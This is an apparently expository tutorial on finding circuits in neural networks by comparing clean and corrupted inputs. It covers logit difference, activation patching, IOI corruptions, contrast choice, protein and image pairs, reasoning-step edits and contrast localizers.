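# Finding circuits in neural networks by comparing matched inputs

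## What a circuit is and what comparing two inputs can show

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as working out from a sentence which of two people receives a gift. Engineers choose how a network learns, but they don't design its circuits. Training sets millions or billions of weights, and the procedures the network learns are stored in them without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these procedures by examining the network's internal computation. Much of the field relies on running the same network on a matched pair of inputs, which differ in one controlled respect, and looking for what changes.

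### Components and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

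The word "component" usually refers to the attention heads and MLP layers, which read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it spreads a fixed amount of weight over that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from the positions that receive weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. In the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk ...", the model's prediction comes from the residual stream at the final "to", a dozen tokens after "Mary", so only attention heads can bring information from "Mary" to that position.

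Written out, the residual stream at the end of the model is a plain sum:

final residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A final matrix turns this sum into scores for the next token. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers apply before a component reads the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a reweighting of the contributions, which is a good approximation for any one input.

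Every component adds its output to the same running total, so any later component can read it. Drawing each component as a node and each such connection as an edge gives a graph of the whole computation. The graph is dense even for a small model. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. These 156 components have more than 11,000 edges between them, not counting edges from the embedding or to the output.

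*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as the subgraph of this graph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit it describes in GPT-2 small includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) originally introduced the term for finer-grained circuits in an image-recognition network, with features as the nodes. These features are directions in the network's activations that stand for something recognisable, such as the wheels and windows that the network combines to detect a car. The definition of Barez and colleagues allows either components or features as nodes. Components are convenient because the architecture already defines them, but a head may have more than one job, so a head in the circuit for one task may do something quite different on other text.

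A circuit is therefore always specific to a task, which researchers usually define by a set of prompts that require it. They separately test whether the subgraph accounts for the behaviour on those prompts by replacing everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### The running example

The sentence about John, Mary and the milk should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, or recipient, so the task of supplying her name is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random places, objects and names that were each a single token. A three-step procedure solves all of these sentences. It lists the names so far, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small uses the circuit of 26 heads to do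 something equivalent.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons why researchers still use the task: the one-token answer is easy to score, GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and researchers can vary the template's names, places and syntax in a controlled way. That control makes matched pairs easy to produce. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves every other word in place. The clean input is the one that produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is the one in which the researcher has changed the relevant information.

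### Logits and the logit difference

The score that a model gives to a candidate token is its logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so only the gaps between logits matter; adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. For IOI the usual measure is one such gap:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has a logit of 12. The logit difference is 3, so "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John", regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the logits were 17 and 14, the difference would still be 3. A component that raises both logits equally because the next word should be a name therefore doesn't change the logit difference.

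Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Its mean probability was only 49 percent, since many words other than the two names can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of just 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because the right name there has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, not just the wrong name.

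In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also prefer the logit difference to other measures because it is roughly additive. The residual stream is a sum and the logits are a nearly linear function of it, so each component contributes roughly its own amount to the difference. Probabilities are not additive in this way. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2 percent to about 1.5 percent, but raises a probability of 30 percent to 76 percent. The logit difference can also rise when only the wrong answer's logit falls, which can happen because an experiment has damaged the model in some general way, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

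### What a controlled comparison isolates

A model does many things at once when it processes a sentence. Its activations reflect that the text is English, that the verb "gave" needs a recipient, that a name is likely to follow, and that some names are more common than others. We can't tell from a single run which of this activity is used for indirect object identification (IOI).

Subtracting the results for two matched inputs cancels any influence that is the same on both. In an invented example, the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is +3 on the clean input, where John gives the milk, and −4 on the corrupted input, where Mary gives it. Suppose this difference is the sum of a constant bias *b* between the names and an effect of who is giving, which is +*e* when John gives and −*e* when Mary does. Then *b* + *e* = 3 and *b* − *e* = −4. Subtracting gives 2*e* = 7, so *e* is 3.5. The bias,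 which is −0.5, cancels, so we can measure *e* without knowing where in the model the bias comes from.

The effects of whatever the two inputs share cancel, so the difference in the result must come from what the researcher changed. This cancellation is exact only where effects add. Where they interact, the result holds for the context the two sentences share but may not hold in any other. The researcher may also have changed more than intended. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name occurs twice, but it also changes the gender of the giver.

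The choice of input pair determines which part of the model the comparison reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome".

| Matched pair | What differs | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" / "Il Colosseo è dentro" | the language | where the model represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in" / "The Louvre is in" | the landmark | the parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it |
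| "The Colosseum is in the city of" / "The Colosseum is in the country of" | the attribute asked for | the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls |

All these pairs concern the same fact about the same building, but a researcher who tried only one of them could get a correct but very incomplete picture. Using the Italian pair also means assuming that the model recalls the location through the same components in both languages. If it does not, the comparison will also pick up some of the components that recall the location.

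Comparing two inputs cannot reveal anything that stays the same across both, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The comparison finds components that deal with one politician or the other. It misses any component that registers that the answer must be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs, even though the model could not answer without it.

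### Three kinds of evidence

A researcher with a matched pair of inputs can compare the model's outputs, compare its activations, or copy an activation from one run into the other. These methods support claims of different strength, and much confusion comes from using one method to draw conclusions that require another.

If the outputs for two matched inputs differ, the model is sensitive to the property that was changed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. Changing one word multiplied the ratio more than ninetyfold. The average effect across all the professions tested was about as large in GPT-2 small,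 but close to zero in a copy of the model with random weights, so the sensitivity came from training. These numbers don't show where in the model the sensitivity is located.

If activations at some place differ consistently over many pairs, information about the property is present there. This test is easy to pass. Changing one word may shift nearly every activation at that position and at later ones, because later positions receive information from earlier ones. Activations before the changed word stay exactly the same, since GPT-type models pass information only forward. Information can also be present by coincidence and have no effect on the network's output. Vig and colleagues raise this objection to probing classifiers, small models that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, since a classifier may succeed by using such information.

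If copying an activation from one run into the other changes the output, the model uses what is at that location. This procedure is called activation patching, and it can single out a small part of a model. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give a second example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embedding of the landmark's name, then restored clean activations one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual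 stream at a single place, the last token of the subject's name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Almost every activation from the noisy tokens onward must have differed between the two runs, but very few of them could recover that much of the probability when restored alone.

A successful patch shows that the model uses the patched location on these inputs and for this particular change, but it doesn't show what information the activation carries. A failed patch shows less, because networks contain backup components that take over when the usual ones are disturbed. The output may then hardly change even though the patched component normally matters.

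### Where the method comes from

The oldest precedent for comparing matched inputs is the minimal pair in linguistics. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that English treats the two vowels as distinct sounds. By 2016 researchers were using similar pairs of sentences to test language models on subject-verb agreement. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Its templates sometimes produced silly sentences, but both sentences in a pair were equally silly, so the model's preference still reflected the grammar.

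Such tests only provide evidence about a model's outputs. In 2020, Vig and colleagues studied the model's internals using causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had set out in 2001 with a medical example. In it, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. The analysis measures how much of the drug's effect on health comes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads the way Pearl treated the aspirin. They also pointed out that researchers can run a network on both versions of a sentence, which has no equivalent in medicine because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

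Meng and colleagues applied the idea to factual recall in 2022 under the name causal tracing. Later that year, Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by intervening repeatedly, working back from the output to the components that feed it and then to the components that feed those. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits still explain how a model produces one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse this way.

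## Choosing a behaviour and building matched inputs

Before building pairs, a researcher needs to choose a behaviour that the model shows reliably, because a model that fails at a task may have no circuit for it. Small models offer few such behaviours. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small answered 92 percent of their IOI prompts correctly, but only 6 percent of simple multiple-choice questions and almost no addition problems. Larger models can do more tasks, but not all equally well. Llama-3.1 8B solved 96 percent of the addition problems and 71 percent of the IOI prompts.

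Researchers often also discard the individual inputs that the model gets wrong. The circuit they find then explains how the model produces correct answers, and may not explain much about its errors.

### From a behaviour to a pair

Building a pair means listing the variables that could affect the answer, then changing one and holding the rest fixed. For IOI, the variables include the names, the order in which they first appear, which name is repeated, and the wording of the template.

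Longer tasks need longer lists. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that draw conclusions from numbered if-then rules and write out every step. At each step the model picks a known fact, decides whether to add another, and names the rule to apply. The researchers built a separate corruption for each thing that these choices could depend on:

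- They changed a fact that the model had used, so that it had to pick a different one.
- They rewrote the conditions of two rules, so that the model had to add a second fact instead of stopping at one.
- They moved the content of the right rule to a different rule number, so that the model had to name that number.
- They replaced the fact that the model had just picked with one that triggers another rule.
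- They rewrote the worked examples in the prompt so that these searched through the facts in a different order.

Two of these corruptions change which rule the model names. Moving a rule's content traces how the model reads the rules, and replacing the chosen fact traces how it uses that fact. All five corruptions keep the prompt's format and length, so a change in the output must come from the altered information.

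If a variable appears in several places, the edit has to change it in all of them. When Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact, they also changed it in the running list of known facts that the model writes at each step. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used lists of names that repeat in a pattern the model should continue. They altered the pattern at every repetition, because the model could still have got the original answer from an unchanged copy earlier in the prompt.

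Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corruption replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes preferring the recipient's name to a random one. This task differs from producing the recipient's name and may involve different components.

The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions, because most methods compare or copy activations position by position. If "John" is one token in the first input and its replacement is two in the second, every later word shifts by one place, and the activation at "gave" in the first input is paired with the activation at the preceding word in the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore used only names that were a single token in every model they tested.

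Answers should be one token long as well, because the logit difference compares the scores of two tokens. Rai and colleagues used only single-token numbers in their additions, so that they would not confuse the circuit for adding with how the model writes a number across several tokens. They ran these experiments only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tokenizer encodes each of these numbers as one token.

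Finally, the change has to affect the output. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of language models closing nested parentheses, describes a simple filter. It keeps a candidate corrupted prompt only if the model scores the new answer above the original one on that prompt. Without such a filter, some pairs produce no difference in output for a patching experiment to explain.

### What each IOI corruption traces

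Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence about John, Mary and the milk. Only the names change, so the table below gives just the three names in order of appearance.

| Names in order | Right answer | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | Mary | |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | which names the sentence contains |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | the recipient's name and position |
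| Mary, John, Mary | John | the recipient's name, but not the position |
| John, Mary, Alice | none | whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | everything that depends on the names |

**New names.** Replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob keeps the pattern, in which the first name is repeated. Components that carry a name's identity behave differently between the two runs. A component that only detects the repetition behaves the same in both, so the comparison misses it. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest replacing one name at a time. "John, Alice, John" changes only the recipient, and "Alice, Mary, Alice" changes only the giver, so "Mary" is still the right answer.

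**Swapped roles.** In "John, Mary, Mary", the recipient changes from Mary to John, and the recipient's position changes from second to first. If a component behaves differently in the two runs, this pair can't show whether it responds to the name or to the position. The pair also misses any component that detects a repeated name regardless of which name it is. Since the two sentences are identical until the third name, comparing them shows nothing about how the model processes the first two names when it reaches them.

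**Swapped positions.** "Mary, John, Mary" exchanges the two names everywhere. The recipient is now John but is still the second name mentioned, so the comparison doesn't pick out components that carry only the position. Heimersheim and Nanda's description of the traced property confirms that the recipient's position stays fixed. They also describe this corruption as moving the names without changing who is the giver and who is the recipient, but in their example Mary becomes the giver.

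Their table leaves out a fourth arrangement of the two names, "Mary, John, John". The recipient is still Mary, but she now comes first, so the pair traces the recipient's position but not her name. A researcher who finds a component with the swapped-roles pair can use the two other arrangements to test whether it responds to name or position.

**A third name.** In "John, Mary, Alice" no name occurs twice. Removing the repeated name solves the clean sentence but can't solve this one, and nothing here favours Mary over John. This pair picks out components that respond to the repetition. It misses those that work the same way with or without it, such as a component that registers that the next word should be a name. Alice is also a new name, so components that carry the giver's name will differ too. Rai and colleagues nevertheless use this corruption for nearly all their versions of IOI, following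 Wang and colleagues.

Replacing the names with three different new ones, as in "Alice, Bob, Charlie", also removes the repetition. Almost every component that depends on the names should then behave differently, so this pair is good for finding those components but poor for working out what each one does. It can't reveal components that respond only to the template, for example to the verb "gave".

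### Narrow changes for exploring, broad ones for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with narrow changes, because a component that responds to a narrow change has few possible functions. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, the comparison finds all the components involved but doesn't show which word each one depends on. Replacing only "Nobel", and then only "Peace", separates the components that depend on each word.

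Broad changes to the input become more useful once a researcher has a proposed circuit to test. In one test, researchers run the model on the clean input and replace all activations outside the circuit, usually with activations from a corrupted input. Suppose the proposed circuit leaves out the components that carry the recipient's position. If the corrupted input is "Mary, John, Mary", the recipient is second in both sentences, so the replacement activations still contain the right position. The model therefore succeeds, and the incomplete circuit passes the test. With "Alice, Bob, Charlie", there is no recipient's position to supply, so the test may reveal that components are missing. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise varying every property the circuit is supposed to handle.

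### Pairs for other tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the tasks show how the input pair and the measure depend on the behaviour.

| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | probability of verbs that agree with "keys", minus probability of verbs that don't |
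| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" | the same, with 1801 in place of 1842 | probability of endings above 42, minus probability of endings up to 42 |
| Negative polarity items | "The customer that the managers liked has" | "No customer that the managers liked has" | logit of "never" − logit of "ever" |
| Country-capital | "France, whose capital," | "Italy, whose capital," | logit of "Paris" − logit of "Rome" |

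Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any" that usually need a negative context. "No customer has ever" is fine, but "The customer has ever" is not. As in the country-capital task, one word is clearly right and another clearly wrong, so the logit difference between them works as a metric. The agreement and greater-than tasks have many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues add up their probabilities.

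All four measures are continuous. If the researchers had counted only right and wrong answers, a component that shifted the output without reversing it would have appeared to do nothing. Continuous measures are also necessary for the faster search methods that rely on gradients.

The country-capital pair is symmetric. Either prompt can serve as the clean one, and the right answer to each is the wrong answer to the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes a set of 145 such pairs of factual prompts and uses each pair in both directions. The greater-than pair is not symmetric, because nearly every ending is a valid answer after 1801, including those above 42. The corruption makes the model put more probability on the earlier years, but the later ones are still valid.

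Changing one variable may take several edits. Hanna and colleagues also tested whether models can form the plural of an invented word, using prompts such as "First, there was one trult. Now there are two". The corrupted version is "First, there were two trults. Now there is one". Changing the expected answer from plural to singular required changing both numbers, both verbs and the noun.

Researchers also have to decide whether the corrupted input should have its own right answer. Hanna and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both studied prompts that list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. In their corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues asked about a different box in the list, so the answer changed from, say, "apple" to "computer". Rai and colleagues asked about a box that wasn't in the list. In the first version, the model finds a match in both runs, so the comparison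 traces which object it retrieves. The second version can also pick up components that respond to the presence of a match. Researchers face a similar choice in IOI between swapping the roles and bringing in a third name.

### Edits that change the answer and edits that preserve it

An edit that changes the right answer helps a researcher find components, because it produces a difference in output that patching can trace. An edit that preserves the answer is more useful for testing a circuit already found. If the circuit carries out the behaviour, it should keep working when someone rephrases the question.

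CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, separates the input pairs used to find a circuit from those used to test it. To change the answer, it can replace a named person or place with another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. To preserve the answer, it can paraphrase the prompt or insert an irrelevant sentence. Inserting a sentence changes the token count, so such pairs would fail the library's alignment step if used to find a circuit. A circuit may fail these tests because circuits can change with the prompt's template.

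Seth and colleagues say that answer-preserving pairs carry no useful signal for attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, and their library warns users who try them. This rule is sensible for paraphrases, but some edits that preserve the answer can still reveal components. The clean sentence "John, Mary, John" and the edited sentence "Mary, John, John" both have "Mary" as the right answer, but the repeated name is the first name in the clean sentence and the second in the edited one. If a component carries only this information, copying its activation from the edited sentence into the clean run would signal to later components that the second name is the repeated one. In the clean sentence that name is "Mary", so the model should become less likely to predict "Mary".

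Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on what the model has to output. In one task from Mueller and colleagues, the model reads that a box is brown and has to pick the letter of the option that says "brown". Reordering the options changes the correct letter but not the colour. Comparing the two orderings can therefore find components that connect the colour to its letter, but will tend to miss those that retrieve the colour from the sentence.

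### Checking pairs before searching for a circuit

Seth and colleagues think the main practical reason circuit research has largely kept to a few standard tasks is that well-formed pairs are hard to build. *Beyond Patching* (2026) likewise describes pairs as feasible for templated tasks such as IOI but much harder to build for natural text and multi-step behaviour; for some tasks there may be no workable pair.

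CircuitKIT tries to catch bad pairs before a researcher spends computing time on them. Seth and colleagues mention eight core checks and name seven:

- Do the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens?
- Is the answer a single token?
- Does the model already answer correctly often enough?
- Is there a clear enough logit difference to work with?
- Are the different answers reasonably balanced across the dataset?
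- Are the pairs distinct from one another?
- Does the corruption keep to the length that the chosen method requires?

The library then grades the dataset green, yellow or red. Yellow means the results may be noisy, and red means the dataset is unsuitable. By default, CircuitKIT drops any pair whose prompts differ in length, though it can instead pad the shorter one with neutral tokens. Dropping pairs avoids spurious differences between misaligned positions, but it may leave a sample with too many common names and words, because these are more likely to be single tokens.

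For pairs that the library generates itself, users can add further checks, including one that measures how much the edit changes the prompt's meaning. These checks are useful but mostly mechanical. Swapping "John" for "Mary" can pass all seven even though it unintentionally changes the gender, so a researcher still has to read the pairs and look for other differences.

### What a badly matched contrast does

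*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of contrast matters. Its method compares two sets of prompts instead of individually matched pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method links features in different layers if they are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. Each link's score is its frequency in prompts that involve the target behaviour minus its frequency in the contrast prompts.

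The links with high enough scores form the circuit. To test it, Saadatinia and colleagues push the model's activations along the directions of the selected features and measure how much the behaviour declines. If they have selected the wrong features, the behaviour should decline only slightly.

The researchers studied two behaviours in the model Gemma-2-2B. These were toxicity in continuations of web text and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a view the user has just expressed. They measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions. They kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts, except in a final condition that redrew both sets at random. The table gives the links shared by the new and original circuits as a percentage of the links that appear in either. The reduction is the average fall in the probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer.

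| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: shared links | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: shared links | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.167 | 100% | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same domain | 82% | 0.191 | 20% | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 36% | 0.170 | 0% | 0.000 |
| General web text | 7% | 0.118 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Both sets redrawn | 43% | 0.175 | 22% | 0.073 |

Even a poor contrast worked fairly well for toxicity. The circuit found using general web text shared few links with the original, but steering with it still achieved about 70 percent of the original reduction in toxicity. For sycophancy, the circuits found using Wikipedia or general web text shared no links with the original and had no effect on the behaviour.

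Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this failure to a difference in format. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the Wikipedia passages were not, so features that respond to answer options would score as highly as features that respond to the user's opinion. Toxic and ordinary web text look much more alike, so toxicity is the main difference between them.

The new draw from the same domain also lost four fifths of the reduction in sycophancy, so the format can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers redrew both sets, the full effect returned, although the new circuits shared only 22 percent of their links with the original. The sycophancy results seem to depend on details of the contrast that nobody has identified. The experiment covers only one model and two behaviours.

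In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result for protein language models. These models treat a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in missing letters. The team studied proteins in which the same segment occurs twice, either exactly or with some differences. They hid one letter in one copy, so that the model could use the other copy to fill it in. To make the corrupted input, they altered that other copy and left the rest of the protein unchanged.

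They compared four ways of altering the segment. The first replaced each amino acid with its most likely evolutionary substitute, according to the standard BLOSUM62 table, so KLRHQ, the start of one segment, became RIKYE. The second used the least likely substitute, which gave CDCCC. The third shuffled the segment, and the fourth hid its letters.

Pomerants and colleagues also checked that the model was responding to the loss of the repeat and not just to damage somewhere in the protein. They applied the same alterations to a control segment, which was the same distance from the hidden letter's segment but on the other side. Altering the repeat harmed the model's predictions much more. Altering only 20 percent of the repeat had a smaller effect than altering half or all of it, so a corruption can fail because it is too weak.

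The researchers then used a version of each method to find circuits in the model ESM-3. They kept only proteins for which the corruption changed the model's prediction, and made each circuit large enough to preserve 85 percent of the model's performance. The most likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, which for inexact repeats contained about 17 percent of the model's attention heads and MLP layers. Circuits from the other methods included most of these components, along with others. Circuits found with one method also performed about as well on corruptions from another.

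The agreement was weaker for individual neurons. The researchers found 83 percent of the neurons they had identified with the most likely substitutes again when they shuffled the segment instead. The figure was 73.5 percent among neurons that seemed to respond to biological properties, such as similarity between amino acids. Using BLOSUM62 to build the pairs might have favoured these neurons, because it measures a kind of similarity itself. Most of them didn't depend on that choice, though roughly a quarter may have.

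The two studies used different methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in their results makes sense. All four protein corruptions removed the same information and kept the length and the surrounding sequence fixed, whereas replacing multiple-choice questions with Wikipedia text changed the format and subject along with the behaviour. How a researcher removes information may matter less than whether anything else in the input changes with it.

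### Matched images

It is harder to change only one thing in an image. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) addressed this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used dataset labels to choose pictures that differ in one described property. In one pair, a puppy lying on grass becomes a goat lying on grass. In another, a happy face becomes an angry one, and the model has to identify the person's emotion.

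These pairs are less closely matched than the text pairs. The labels differ by only one word, but the puppy and the goat are in different photographs, with different lighting and grass. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that such differences matter little because image models recognise objects against many backgrounds. That is an assumption about the model under study, and a component that responds to the background could still show up in the comparison.

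Editing a single picture gives a closer match. The same researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, for example turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. Patching with these pictures gave results much like those from the photographs, although the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers. *V-SEAM* (2025) also edits images, changing an object, one of its attributes, or its relation to another object. Other researchers still add random noise to the whole image, as in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). This requires no second picture but degrades all the visual information at once.

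## Comparing outputs and activations without intervening

The simplest way to use a matched pair is to run the model on both inputs, without changing anything inside it, and compare the results. Comparing outputs can rule out some explanations of how the model does a task, and comparing activations can suggest where to look for the circuit.

### Ruling out algorithms from outputs alone

Outputs are most informative when two candidate algorithms give different answers to the same input. For the IOI sentence with the names "John, Mary, John", a model could arrive at "Mary" by finding the name that occurs once or by repeating the second name. These rules give different answers for "Mary, John, John", where "Mary" occurs once but "John" comes second. A model that answers "Mary" to both sentences can't be using the second-name rule. It could still be avoiding whichever name came last, since that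 also gives "Mary" both times.

Warstadt and colleagues built similar disagreements into BLiMP, their benchmark of minimal pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In "The sisters bake", the subject is also the nearest noun, so a model can use either to get the right verb form. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the nearest noun is "Cheryl", which is singular and would give "bakes". A model that used only the nearest noun would fail every pair like this.

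In 2019, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network, both beat chance on sentences with a misleading noun before the verb, so neither can have relied on the nearest noun alone. But GPT-2 scored 22 percentage points lower on these sentences than on sentences without such a noun, and the LSTM scored 20 points lower, so they can't have followed the subject reliably.

A model may pass one set of pairs without having learned the grammatical rule being tested. BLiMP includes the pair "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find". Only "what" is grammatical here, because "find" has no other object. In other pairs the verb does have an object, so "that" is right. The models in the 2019 tests mostly passed the pairs that required "that" and failed the ones that required "what". A model that merely preferred "that" would get the same results. Warstadt and colleagues therefore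 advise using several sets of pairs before concluding that a model has learned a grammatical rule.

The choice of measure can also let a model pass for the wrong reason. BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences. A model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous". Comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" straight after "The cats" avoids this problem. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two measures gave similar results across the whole benchmark but differed on some sets of pairs.

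Outputs can't show where in the model a computation happens, however good the pairs are. A model could use three attention heads in one layer, or thirty heads spread over ten layers, to find the name that occurs once, and give the same answers either way.

### Editing a reasoning step and patching it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether the answer depends on a written step, researchers often edit the step and let the model continue from there. This method compares outputs, since only the text changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared this method with activation patching on the same items.

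The researchers gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y". Each question required the model to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at every step. For each step, the researchers prepared another version of the problem in which one altered fact led to a different name, and worked out the new final answer. They counted an intervention as a success only if the model gave that particular answer, because general damage to the model's computation could also have changed its answer.

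In the text test, they replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest. In the patching test, they left the text unchanged, took the activations from a run in which the model had written the other name, and copied them into the original run at one layer, only at the name's tokens.

In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. Patching at layer 8 produced it 76.9 percent of the time, and patching a random position instead produced it 11.3 percent of the time. On matched items, the gap between text edits and layer 8 patches was 11.4 percentage points. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer for 111 steps, and only the patch did for 14. The gap was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for chains of two facts compared with 6.6 points for chains of six.

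Qwen3-1.7B scored lower on both tests, with 67.6 percent for editing and 54.8 percent for patching. Its patching score fell from 68.4 percent on two-step problems to 29.7 percent on six-step problems, while the larger model's score hardly changed.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's answer depends on its stated steps, and that text-editing scores are best treated as upper bounds. However, part of the gap between text editing and patching may come from patching itself. Editing a word changes its activations at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original activations in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to them. To estimate the highest score patching could reach, the researchers also patched the underlying fact in the prompt. This produced the predicted answer in 83 percent of cases, still less often than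 text editing did.

Unlike text editing, patching also showed how the effect depended on the layer. In the larger model, patching worked at layers 4 and 8 but had no effect by layer 20 of 36, probably because information about the name had already moved to later token positions. The experiment covers only two small models from one family, on an artificial lookup task.

### How a contrast localizer works

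A contrast localizer compares activations across two sets of inputs to find the parts of a model that respond differently to them. The method comes from neuroscience. To find the brain regions that process language, researchers scan people while they read sentences and lists of non-words, and select the regions that respond more to the sentences. For a language model, the procedure is:

1. Choose two sets of inputs, one that requires the function under study and one that is similar but doesn't require it.
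2. Run the model on every input and record the activation of each unit. A unit here is usually one number in the residual stream after one layer, so it is much smaller than a component. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream, which makes 131,072 units. Researchers either take the activation at the last token or average over all the tokens.
3. Score each unit by how clearly its activations differ between the two sets.
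4. Select the units with the highest scores, usually the top 1 percent. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 1,300 units.
5. Ablate the selected units, usually by setting them to zero, and compare the loss in performance with the loss from ablating the same number of random units.

Only the last step is an intervention. Without it, the researcher knows which units respond to the contrast but not whether the model's output depends on them.

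The usual score is the *t*-value from Welch's *t*-test:

*t* = (mean of set A − mean of set B) / √(variance of A / size of A + variance of B / size of B)

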